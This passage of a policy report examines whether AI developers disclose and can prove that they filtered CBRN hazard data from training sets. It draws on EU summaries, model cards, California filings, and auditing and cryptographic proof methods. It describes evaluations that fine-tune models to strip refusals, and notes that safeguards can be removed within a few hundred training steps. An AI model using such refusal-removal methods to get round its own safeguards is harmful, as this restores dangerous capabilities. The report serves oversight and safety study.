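Thinking Machines Lab's EU summary for Inkling doesn't mention CBRN risks. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026), which has the same date, reports that the company tested the model's CBRN knowledge, including in versions with refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. It also states that the company's data processing "may include" filtering "to advance safety or other objectives". Someone who read only the summary might conclude that the company had ignored the subject. Even someone who read both documents wouldn't know whether it filtered CBRN data.

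A summary that doesn't mention a hazard filter is stronger evidence that none was used when the rest of the summary is detailed. If a company writes "N/A" in the optional field and one vague sentence in the illegal content field, we can infer almost nothing from the omission. The Apertus developers, by contrast, described a toxicity classifier, several quality filters and a method against memorisation, none of which they were required to mention. If they had also filtered for weapons knowledge, they would probably have said so. NVIDIA's list is detailed enough to include profanity but doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, which is some evidence that its guard model had no separate category for them.

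## Comparing the summary with what the developer says elsewhere

A developer that doesn't mention hazardous-data filtering in its EU summary may have described it elsewhere, most likely in a model card or system card. These are the developer's own reports on a model's training, tests and safeguards. Unlike the summary, they are written largely for readers interested in safety.

A comparison is useful only if both documents are about the same model and about removing data before training. Developers also use "filter" for software that blocks dangerous questions in a finished product, and they publish research on filters they may never have used in a product.

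### The filter that OpenAI reused for gpt-oss

OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The statement is in the past tense, applies to two named models and identifies a hazard and a particular filter. None of the 16 EU summaries has a sentence about hazardous data that does all of this.

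Readers have to go back to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) to find out what the filter was, and it covers this in one sentence. OpenAI writes that it uses its Moderation API and safety classifiers to remove data that could contribute to "harmful content or information hazards", including CBRN, child sexual abuse material, hateful content and violence. The Moderation API is a general tool for detecting content such as hate and violence, so the classifiers probably did most of the CBRN filtering. In the same passage, OpenAI says that most of its effective safeguards come after pre-training, because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms".

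A research paper that OpenAI published with the models adds one more detail. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company also cut several biology datasets by about half. The model card's description of the pre-training data doesn't mention this. Together, the three documents give the following answers to the filter checklist:

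| Fact | What OpenAI has published about gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Hazard definition | "Certain harmful data" on CBRN, especially biosecurity |
| Training stages covered | Pre-training |
| Method and threshold | The GPT-4o filters, which used the Moderation API and safety classifiers; no threshold |
| Error rates | Not stated |
| Amount removed | Not stated for the CBRN filter; several biology datasets cut by about half |
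| Exceptions | None stated |
| Tests of the resulting model | Many tests of biological ability, but no comparison with a version that lacked only the CBRN filter |

The filter OpenAI reused from GPT-4o may perform differently on the training data for gpt-oss. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on data up to October 2023, while gpt-oss has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and its training data focused on science, technology and coding. OpenAI doesn't say whether it checked how well the filter worked on this data, or whether it ran the filter on the science problems it used in post-training.

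#### Why several OpenAI documents count as one witness

The card, OpenAI's web version of it, and the paper are best treated as a single source on the filter. The web version repeats the card's sentence about the filter exactly, and the paper's sentence is nearly the same. Wallace and colleagues wrote the paper at OpenAI, presumably from the same internal records used for the card. If the filter had failed to run on one of the datasets and nobody had noticed, all three documents would contain the same error.

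Independent confirmation would require someone to examine the data or the filter's records without relying on OpenAI's account. Outside experts from the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio, along with the researcher Daniel Kang, reviewed part of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The recommendations that OpenAI describes concern its tests and simulated attacks on the model, not the CBRN filter.

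Reading the documents together is still useful because each can add facts that the others lack. For instance, outsiders would not know about the halved biology data without the paper. Comparing the documents can also reveal contradictions in a company's statements. But agreement between the statements adds little evidence that any one of them is true.

#### What OpenAI reports about the effect

OpenAI has not published a separate measurement of the CBRN filter's effect. The closest thing is a short comparison, in the paper by Wallace and colleagues, of gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model that scored about the same on general science and mathematics tests. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini, so the researchers expected it to do better on biology. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing dangerous questions, using the same material as for gpt-oss, so that refusals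 would not distort the scores. The two models then performed about equally well on biology, and the researchers concluded that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

This is weak evidence about the CBRN filter, even though the researchers present it as a finding about filtering. They identify the halving as the difference between the models' data, but don't say whether the data for o4-mini had also passed through the CBRN filter. If it had, the comparison shows nothing about that filter. The two models may also differ in many other ways, whereas *Deep Ignorance* trained matching models with and without its filter. Halving a dataset is also a mild measure, since a fact that appears in many documents will probably survive the loss of half of them.

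Wallace and colleagues also suggest, more hopefully, that if extra biology data made so little difference to o4-mini, an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it by training the model on the removed documents. Their simulated attacker had a computing budget of at least a million dollars and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The attacker also gave the model practice with a web browser and data from human experts.

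The results of that attack show how much biology gpt-oss could still handle. The released model scored zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human experts, though some of this ability may have come from the web, because OpenAI let the model browse during the test. The retrained model stayed below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI concluded that even this version fell short of its "High" threshold, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

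OpenAI doesn't credit the filter with that result, and the model might have stayed below the threshold without it. OpenAI reports using a CBRN filter on gpt-oss, but the published evidence doesn't show that the filter made the model safer.

#### The summary that nobody has found

OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the duty to publish a summary began, so the later deadline for older models doesn't apply.

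On 2 December 2026, almost 16 months later, the AI Accountability Lab still listed gpt-oss among the models without a summary, along with OpenAI's Sora 2, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab may have missed a document, but gpt-oss's age wouldn't explain a missing summary, because OpenAI filed one for GPT-5.2 more than seven months after that model reached the EU market.

The missing summary raises a question about compliance with Article 53, but it isn't evidence against the filtering claim. OpenAI could have run the filter as the card describes and still have failed to publish the summary. A summary like its others would probably contain less about the filter than the card does, since OpenAI doesn't name CBRN in them.

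A summary would tell readers more about the data that OpenAI filtered. In the card, OpenAI describes the pre-training data only as "a text-only dataset with trillions of tokens" and names its main subjects. If a summary listed the main sources, readers could ask whether a filter from 2024 suited them.

### When the form explains the gap

OpenAI's wording may help explain why EU summaries leave out CBRN filters. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI lists its CBRN filtering together with another measure: "We use advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information from training data." The summary that OpenAI filed for GPT-6 Astra two years later includes that exact sentence twice but not the sentence about CBRN.

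The template focuses on legal rights, which cover personal data but not the removal of weapons knowledge. This plausibly explains why the summary mentions only the former. An employee searching older documents for answers to the form's questions could easily have copied the sentence about personal data and left out the one about weapons knowledge without meaning to hide anything.

OpenAI may also have replaced the CBRN filter, stopped using it, or preferred not to draw attention to the subject. The summary doesn't show which explanation is correct. The cards for GPT-4o and gpt-oss don't either, because a company can change its filters from one model to the next. Only a statement about GPT-6 Astra would show that OpenAI claims to have filtered CBRN data for it.

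A gap is more significant if the form plainly called for the missing information. An outright contradiction would be more serious still. For example, a company might claim in a model card that it filtered all its pre-training data, but describe in the summary a dataset that it used exactly as downloaded.

### What Anthropic and others report about current models

Anthropic (2026) publishes short descriptions of its models on its Transparency Hub website. For Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it reports "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The same phrase appears in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one earlier model, so it is evidently the company's standard wording.

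"Classification" could equally refer to a classifier that removes CBRN documents or one that sorts text by language or quality. Chen and colleagues filtered CBRN data in a research experiment, but Anthropic doesn't say in its descriptions of the released models that it used their filter or any other for such data.

Anthropic also writes in the Transparency Hub that it protects these models with "automated filters" against chemical and biological misuse. These filters detect and block attempts to get help with weapons while people are using the model. They don't remove anything from the training data, though someone searching the Hub for "filters" and "biological" could think they do.

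Anthropic treats all three models as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons. If the company did filter CBRN data, it didn't remove enough to rule out that ability. Opus 5.5, the most capable of the three, has broader safeguards that also restrict some biology research. Anthropic attributes the models' safety mainly to what it blocks and doesn't cite removing data as a reason.

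The EU summaries don't resolve the ambiguity. By December the AI Accountability Lab had found summaries for Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, but it listed Sonnet 5.5 neither as having a summary nor as missing one. The summary for the earlier Claude Opus 5 is no more specific than the Transparency Hub. Even together, the model card and summary for Thinking Machines Lab's open-weight model Inkling are also too vague to show whether the company filtered CBRN data.

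For Google, the summary may be more useful than the model card. Open Future found only a "very brief" description of training data in the model card for Gemini 3, much like those Google had published for earlier models. The summary for Gemini 3 Pro at least gives examples of what Google's safety filtering may target.

### California's question about purpose

Unlike the EU template, California's law on training data, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), requires developers to explain why they processed their data. Developers of generative AI systems offered to the public in California must publish a high-level summary covering 12 kinds of information, and the first deadline was 1 January 2026. The ninth kind, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, is whether the developer did any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the datasets,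 including "the intended purpose of those efforts".

Removing hazardous documents is a way of cleaning a dataset for safety. The California item is mandatory and isn't limited to illegal content, so it covers a CBRN filter more directly than anything in the EU template does. But a developer can answer it in one sentence and doesn't have to report the amount removed, the error rates or any test of the result.

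#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and covers all the company's systems at once. On processing, OpenAI writes that it uses "a variety of techniques" to improve the "performance and accuracy" of its models. It mentions steps to reduce personal information, but not safety filtering or CBRN. Its stated purposes vary between documents:

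| OpenAI document | Stated purpose of filtering or processing | Does it name CBRN? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o system card | Removing harmful content and information hazards | Yes |
| gpt-oss model card | "To improve the safety of the model" | Yes |
| California filing | "Performance and accuracy" | No |
| EU summary for GPT-6 Astra | "Quality and safety" | No |

The form excuses the omission much less in California than in the EU, because California requires developers to state the purpose of their data cleaning. OpenAI's filing leaves out a purpose that the company had already published in two model reports. If the filing covers GPT-4o or gpt-oss, as its general wording suggests, it is incomplete on this point.

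The omission still doesn't suggest concealment, because the information was already public and OpenAI refers readers of the filing to its system cards. More likely, the company wrote the shortest answer it thought the law would allow. Even when asked directly, a company can leave out a filter that it has described elsewhere.

#### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's filing is longer than OpenAI's, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) describes it as more structured. Goodwin expects other developers to model their filings on these two. If they do, readers can't expect much detail about hazardous data in any of the filings.

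Johnston is much harsher in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, arguing that the filing is too vague to add anything to what people already knew about the industry, including how the company filters its data. One of the four types of data that Anthropic lists is "safety and adversarial data". Anthropic used this data for training, so the entry doesn't record what the company removed.

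Johnston ran Anthropic's filing through an AI-detection tool, which rated the whole document as machine-written. Detectors can be wrong, and a company can check and approve a text that a model drafted. In a more informative test, Johnston asked Claude to write a deliberately vague filing for an imaginary AI company, and some of the phrases were nearly identical to Anthropic's. Such wording can't be good evidence of what Anthropic did with its data, because it also suits a company that doesn't exist.

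Johnston also criticises the law itself for requiring dates and other minor details but not specifically covering information about biological weapons or the steps taken to filter it. The item on cleaning covers such filtering in general terms, but a developer that runs dozens of cleaning steps can give a broad purpose for them without mentioning the one that deals with weapons.

#### xAI's challenge in court

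xAI published a filing under AB 2013 too, which Johnston considers similarly vague, and it is also suing to stop California from enforcing the law. The company argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the required information is a trade secret. In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. PPC Land (2026) identifies the judge as Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California.

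According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and criticised the company for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals". He did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed. In July the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency from AI companies (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). On 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to reverse the ruling. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

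Developers could use the trade-secret argument to avoid describing their hazard filters. In a commentary on the case, the legal research group LawAI argues that a company with a secret and valuable method of filtering data could still disclose that it filters its data without giving the method away. xAI has already disclosed in its EU summaries that it filters data, so it would struggle to show that this general fact is a secret. But if developers need to disclose only that general fact, California could win the case and still receive filings that don't mention weapons.

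## Testing a filtering claim from outside

Summaries, model cards and California filings are all developers' own accounts of their work. To test a filtering claim instead of comparing one statement with another, an outsider needs the training data, the filter, the model itself or a technical record of the training run. Each kind of access answers different parts of the claim:

| What the outsider has | Disclosed? | Applied? | Effective? |
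|---|---|---|---|
| The summary alone | Yes | No | No |
| The data and the filtering code | Yes | Yes, if the developer really trained the model on that data | Only in part: they show what the filter missed |
| The model alone | No | No | Only in part: tests show what the model can do, but not why |
| A proof of training | Only if the proof covers the filter | Yes, in principle | No, without tests of the model |

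### The summary alone

A summary can show that a provider disclosed a filter, but its figures can't show whether the provider used one. Take a provider that collects 15 trillion tokens of text and then removes hazardous documents:

| Share removed | Tokens left | Size band in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| 0.1% | 14.985 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| 1% | 14.85 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
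| 10% | 13.5 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| 40% | 9 trillion | 1 billion to 10 trillion |

The provider would tick a different box only if it cut more than a third of the corpus, about four times the share of documents that the word list in *Deep Ignorance* removed. Even then, readers couldn't detect the cut, because the European Commission doesn't ask for the size before filtering. A corpus that shrank from 15 trillion tokens to 9 trillion looks the same as one that started at 9 trillion. An exact figure, such as the 17 trillion tokens that the Apertus developers reported, doesn't show how much was removed either.

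A complete list of crawled domains wouldn't help much either. Suppose a scientific publisher's website supplies 2 million pages and the filter removes 2,000 of them. The site would keep its place on the list, since the ranking depends on how much the provider scraped, not how much it kept.

The AI Accountability Lab found that most providers that use Common Crawl don't name the edition, so readers usually can't compare the data before and after filtering either. Even if a provider named the edition, an auditor would need the provider's filtered copy to work out how much the filter removed.

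### Open data and code

A developer that publishes its training data and filtering code lets outsiders repeat the filtering. An auditor would download the right versions of the original datasets, run the published filter with the same threshold, and compare the result with the data the developer says it used. If the two match, the filter produced that data. A few differences may not matter, since a new software version could move documents with borderline scores across the threshold.

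*Deep Ignorance* is the best candidate for such a test of a hazard filter, because the researchers released their filtering code, data and models. Their filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which a well-equipped university could probably manage.

The Apertus developers set out to be just as open with much larger models. In their summary for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute calls the preparation of the data "entirely reproducible", but in July 2026 some of the parts were still missing:

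| Part of Apertus 1.5 | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| List of pre-training datasets | Published |
| Datasets as the developers republish them | Promised |
| Code for preparing pre-training text | Previous version only |
| Code for preparing post-training text | Previous version only |
| Code for preparing images and audio | Published |
| Details of crawled pages | None, although the developers ticked "yes" for crawling |
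| Details of synthetic data | None, although the developers ticked "yes" for using it |

The missing text code may not matter much, because the developers used the same codebase for both versions and describe the changes as slight. An auditor could get close to the same result with the old code. The crawled pages are a bigger gap. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the summary full marks for public data sources but only about 2% for the transparency of its crawled data. The summary's "yes" to crawling may be a mistake, since the developers reported none for the first version, but if they did collect pages themselves, an outsider cannot check them.

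The first version is easier to audit. The OSAI Index, which compares how open models are, rates this version's code and data sheets as well documented. The developers also published their toxicity classifier on Hugging Face, along with tags for billions of web pages that appear to mark which pages comply with website owners' opt-outs. With tags like these, an auditor can check the filter's decision on a single page without running anything. A developer that filters hazardous data has good reason to publish less, since a public record of every document it removed would also show people where to find hazardous material.

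Even a perfect reproduction of the Apertus data would confirm only that the developers used the filters they claim to have used, and none of those targets weapons knowledge. But the text is public, so anyone can search it for hazardous documents.

#### Searching the Apertus data

Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) have already built a tool for this. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* describes how they made 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train the first Apertus models searchable by word and phrase. The whole project, including trial runs, took less than 0.1% of the computation used to train Apertus. They used ordinary search software but ran it on one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Indexing the English educational pages took about six days, and indexing the higher-quality European-language pages took 17.

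They then searched for a short list of terms related to chemical weapons. Almost 3 million English documents contained at least one of the terms, as did about 1.5 million in seven other languages. Most of these hits are probably harmless, because the most common terms were the names of ordinary chemicals that people mention for many other reasons. The researchers warn that removing such general terms everywhere would badly damage a model. Fewer hits came from rare terms much more closely linked to weapons, and many of those were in languages other than English.

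Altemir Mariñas and colleagues also report that the toxicity filter for the first Apertus models covered nine languages and left text in less common languages unfiltered. A hazard filter built the same way would miss hazardous text in those other languages.

#### What a clean sample can show

A word search finds only what the searcher thought to look for. Auditors can avoid this by drawing documents at random and having experts read them. If the experts read 3,000 documents and find nothing hazardous, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of the corpus is hazardous. If a share *p* of the corpus were hazardous, the chance of drawing 3,000 harmless documents would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%.

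In a corpus of 10 billion documents, however, 0.1% is 10 million. Lowering the limit takes a great deal of reading:

| Documents read, none of them hazardous | Upper limit on the hazardous share | Upper limit in 10 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1,000 |

One person reading a document a minute would need about two and a half working years to read 300,000. The limits are upper bounds, and the true number might be zero. They also hold only if the experts recognise every hazardous document they read, which is hard when the danger lies in a technical detail.

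The number of documents probably matters more than their share. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues reported counts for this reason, citing research in which what a model learned depended on how often the information occurred, not on its share of the data. Some documents also occur many times. The Apertus developers used a dataset that deliberately repeats high-quality pages, and about 68% of the documents in its European part were duplicates, often with up to eight copies. A well-written scientific paper that a filter missed could be among them.

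Auditors can set a lower limit on the number of hazardous documents, without checking more documents, by sampling where hazardous ones are most likely to be. If a word list flagged 8.42% of the corpus, as the one in *Deep Ignorance* did, and 3,000 random documents from the flagged group were all harmless, the limit would fall from 10 million to about 840,000. But this assumes that the list flags every hazardous document, and auditors have no more reason to trust their own word list than the developer's.

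#### Why most flags are false alarms

Running a classifier over the whole corpus avoids the reading, but it creates a different problem. Suppose one document in 100,000 is hazardous, and the classifier catches 95% of hazardous documents and correctly passes 99% of harmless ones. In 10 billion documents, it would produce these results:

| | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 100,000 | 9,999,900,000 |
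| Flagged | 95,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 9,899,901,000 |

The classifier flags about 100 million documents, and only about one in a thousand of them is hazardous. Hazardous documents are such a tiny part of the corpus that the 1% of harmless documents it flags by mistake far outnumber the 95% of hazardous documents it catches.

An auditor therefore can't learn much from the number of flags. The classifier would flag 100.09 million documents if the corpus contained 100,000 hazardous ones, and 100 million if it contained none. If it passed 98.9% of harmless documents instead of 99%, the total would rise by 10 million, so a small error in the auditor's estimate of that rate would hide the difference of 90,000.

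The same arithmetic applies to a developer's report of how much data it removed. With this classifier, a developer could truthfully say its hazard filter removed 1% of the corpus, but 99.9% of what it removed would be harmless. Anyone who read the 1% as the amount of hazardous data found would overestimate that amount about a thousandfold.

Running a second classifier on the flagged documents would remove some of the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about one in 12 of the documents flagged by both would be hazardous, which is enough for experts to usefully check a sample. In practice the two would probably make many of the same errors, because the features that lead one to flag a harmless virology paper are likely to lead the other to flag it too.

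### The model alone

Most developers publish neither their data nor their filters, so outsiders can usually test only the model. If it answers questions about weapons-related biology badly, a filter is one possible explanation. The model may also have learned to refuse such questions or to give worse answers than it could, or it may be bad at science in general. The relevant material may also be missing from its training data by accident, for example because scientific publishers opted out.

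Further tests can rule out some of these explanations. An outsider can compare the model's scores across subjects, since a model that is weak in general will also do badly on ordinary biology and chemistry. Someone who has the weights can train the model a little further and see how quickly the hazardous knowledge returns. *Deep Ignorance* cites studies in which safeguards added after pre-training failed within several hundred steps or fewer, whereas its own filtered models lasted much longer. Slow recovery is some evidence that the model never learned the material, but it doesn't show why the model didn't learn it. Later experiments found much faster recovery in filtered models, so quick recovery doesn't prove there was no filter.

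Good answers don't disprove a filtering claim either, since filters miss documents and models can infer some of what is missing. An outsider needs an unfiltered version of the model to separate the filter's effect from everything else. *Deep Ignorance* released one, but commercial developers generally don't. The model's score matters more than its cause to someone who mainly wants to know how dangerous the model is.

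Testers can sometimes show that a model was trained on a particular document by getting the model to reproduce it. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues mention researchers who extracted personal details from GPT-2 and ChatGPT this way. If a model reproduced a long passage from a document that its developer claimed to have removed, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Failure to reproduce it would prove little, because models don't memorise most of their training data. The Apertus developers also trained their model not to repeat long passages, so it might not reproduce even a document that was certainly in the data.

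### Proving what a model learned from

Publishing a dataset doesn't show that the developer trained its model on that data, and most companies won't publish their datasets. Researchers are trying to solve both problems with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement about secret information without revealing the information.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called ZkAudit. First, the developer commits to its dataset and model by publishing short digital fingerprints of them, and proves that training on that dataset produced that model. After this it can't swap in a cleaner dataset, because the fingerprint wouldn't match. Later, an auditor can choose a calculation to run on the secret data, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it did the calculation correctly. An auditor could use this to find out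 how many documents score above a given threshold on a hazard classifier. However, the survey describes proofs of training as still at the prototype stage.

#### What a proof costs

The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce a proof, since checking one takes seconds or less. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, even though the method adjusts only a small added part of the model. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps one after another would take 33 to 67 hours. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a single step also involves about 2.9 terabytes of data in the chip's memory, which the software has to process one layer at a time.

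Proving how a model was trained is harder than proving that a finished model produced a particular answer. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that the proof must also cover how the training method adjusts the weights and randomly picks its data. Chips also do the training in fast, approximate arithmetic, but most proof systems need exact arithmetic, so they must first convert the whole calculation.

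Xia and colleagues also describe a proof that skips the training steps and takes less computation. The developer proves how well its secret model performs on text that an auditor has chosen. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main calculations for a 512-token passage took 131 seconds. An auditor could conceivably use this method to measure a secret model's hazardous knowledge and help judge whether a filter worked. The result would be as ambiguous as that of any other test of the model alone.

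#### A proposal that covers filtering

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that developers make binding promises before training starts and prove during training that they are keeping them. One example, which applies directly to filtering, is a promise that the share of the data flagged by a public classifier will stay below a set limit.

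The developer would publish fingerprints of its data, its starting weights and its training plan. During training, it would keep publishing fingerprints of intermediate results, while a separate device recorded the traffic between the computers. An auditor could then pick a random moment in the run, and the developer would have to prove that the promised data and procedure produced the traffic the device recorded. To support its promise about filtering, the developer would run the classifier on a sample of the data as part of the proof.

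The paper proposes calculating the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample can differ from the whole. By this formula, a sample needs about 1.5 million documents to give 95% confidence that the true share is at most 0.1 percentage points above the share in the sample. This is far more than the 3,000 in the earlier example because the formula covers any share, not only very small ones.

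Such a proof would be better evidence than anything now available of whether the provider applied a filter, but it would show little about how well the filter worked. If the provider filtered its data with the same public classifier, every document in the sample would pass, including the hazardous ones that the classifier misses.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. They cite an earlier estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Most of the saving comes from checking random parts of the calculation instead of all of it. They haven't built the system yet, and they expect a usable first version to take about three years. They list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust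 each weight, was done correctly for a network of a million parameters or more. Many leading models also rely on both reinforcement learning and a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, and the scheme doesn't yet cover either.

#### Cheaper records of training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that already works on small models. During training, the software keeps a signed record of each step, with fingerprints of the data used and of the weights before and after. It then repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change in the weights. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

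A checker can use the record to find out whether a particular text was in the training data, and so could test a filtering claim by looking up a document that the developer says it removed. But the checker would already need a copy of the document, and the system would probably miss a translation or paraphrase because it compares fingerprints of the text.

Random checks also work better against large cheats than small ones. Repeating a random 1% of steps would catch a cheat spread over 300 steps about 95% of the time, but a cheat confined to one step only 1% of the time. Liu and Sharma tested their system mainly against attempts to poison a model with bad data, and it caught nearly all of those large enough to matter. The system also depends on scrambled software, and they acknowledge they are assuming that the developer can't alter or imitate it.

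Purely statistical methods require even fewer resources. A model briefly fits the data it has just seen a little too closely, so comparing copies saved during training shows roughly when it learned from which data. Liu and Sharma found that this kind of check can't reliably detect extra data the developer didn't declare. This is a serious weakness for testing a filtering claim, because documents that a developer claimed to have removed but secretly trained on would be undeclared data.

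#### What the proofs take for granted

Even a perfect proof of training shows only that a developer used the dataset it committed to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attacks in which the developer forges that dataset, and notes that earlier work makes a similar assumption. A developer might commit to a dataset full of hazardous documents and prove that it trained on them. The proof helps with a filtering claim only if someone also checks what is in the dataset.

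Companies may also worry about exposing their secrets. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that proofs of training could give assurance under the EU AI Act, but notes that they generally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their scheme partly to keep the training procedure private.

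Some designs use proofs only as a fallback. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the preferred method is to examine the evidence on computers with no outside connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as the backup "if and when they mature". Xia and colleagues also discuss chips with a protected area that can confirm what software is running inside it. These chips are fast, but everyone has to trust the company that made them.

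A simpler arrangement may be enough for a narrow question, such as how many documents a classifier flags. The provider and the auditor could agree on a short program, inspect it together, run it on the provider's own computers and release only the result. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology, demonstrated a similar arrangement in which both sides could inspect the code, according to an article in Lawfare. The auditor would still need some assurance that the provider had run the program on the real training data, and the provider would have to agree to the check.

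## What the AI Office can check, and how the template could be changed

The AI Office has to ask a provider for information about a hazard filter, but it can ask for almost everything a reader would want to know, including records that the public will never see. The questions that news outlets have reported since August 2026 concern copyright, security and safety incidents, not the filtering of training data.

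### The documentation behind the summary

Unlike the public summary, a provider's technical documentation has to cover filtering. *Annex XI* (2024) of the AI Act, which lists what this documentation must contain, requires information about the training data, including "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering etc)". The requirement isn't limited to filtering for illegal content. It applies only "where applicable", but a provider that ran a hazard filter could hardly argue that the requirement didn't apply.

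The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the list into a form. Companies choose whether to sign the code, and signatories may record the same information in another format. These entries bear on filtering:

| Entry in the form | What the provider gives | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Data curation methodologies | About 300 words on how it processed the raw data | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model |
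| Measures to detect unsuitable data sources | About 400 words on its methods, "including but not limited to" those for illegal content | AI Office, national authorities |
| How it obtained and selected data | About 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Number of data points | The size of the training data, to two significant figures for the AI Office and one for national authorities | AI Office, national authorities |

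The entry on unsuitable sources covers more than the template's illegal content field. A collection of papers on dangerous pathogens might well be unsuitable for a general chatbot even though the papers are legal. But the provider judges suitability by the uses it intends for the model, so a company that sells to biologists might consider the same papers essential.

Even a fully completed form would leave out several of the seven facts on the filter checklist, because it doesn't ask for the filter's error rates, the amount removed or the exceptions. The more precise size helps little, because it describes only the data that remained after filtering and is too coarse to show a small cut. If a provider removed 1% of 15 trillion tokens, the remaining 14.85 trillion would still round to 15 trillion. The AI Office would have to ask further questions, and signatories agree to supply "any additional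 information" it needs for its tasks.

#### Who can read it, and when

The AI Office must request this documentation, stating the legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work at the time. National authorities request it through the AI Office, mainly to assess a high-risk system that one company has built on another's model. The AI Office and the national authorities must keep the information confidential. Signatories keep old versions for ten years after the model reaches the market, so in 2030 the AI Office could still request what a provider recorded about a filter in 2026.

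Companies that build on a model get their part of the documentation directly from the provider, without going through the AI Office. They can ask for more if they need it to understand what the model can and can't do, and signatories normally have to reply within 14 days. A company that makes software for hospital laboratories, for example, would have good reason to ask whether a filter had removed virology material. It might therefore learn about a hazard filter before the AI Office does, although the provider can still protect its trade secrets.

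The public has no right to any of this. The European Commission only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it.

The main gap is the exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. For these models, the AI Office may have little more documentation than the public does. If OpenAI's gpt-oss models qualify for this exemption, the company didn't have to document its CBRN filtering for the regulator, even as briefly as it did in its published model card.

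### Filtering in the Code of Practice

The code also has a *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to assess the risks of these models and use safety measures to keep those risks acceptable. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, lists examples of measures that may be appropriate, including filtering and cleaning training data, changing the model's behaviour, and releasing it in stages. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, another law firm's summary, also lists filtering. Because filtering is only an example, a signatory can rely on other safeguards, such as blocking dangerous requests.

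A signatory that relies on a filter should have to explain it to the regulator. Under the commitments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories send the AI Office a Model Report on how they assessed and reduced the risks before they place a model on the market. If a provider argues that its model is safe enough partly because it removed weapons-related biology from the data, the report should include the evidence. Signatories also recognise "the importance of continuously assessing" how effective their safety measures are, so a description of the filter without any test results would be a weak explanation.

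The AI Office gets the Model Report without having to ask for it, so the report is the most promising document for checking a filtering claim. The public sees at most a summarised version, which signatories publish "as necessary". Companies that haven't signed the code must show in some other way that they meet the same legal duties.

### Powers over the summary

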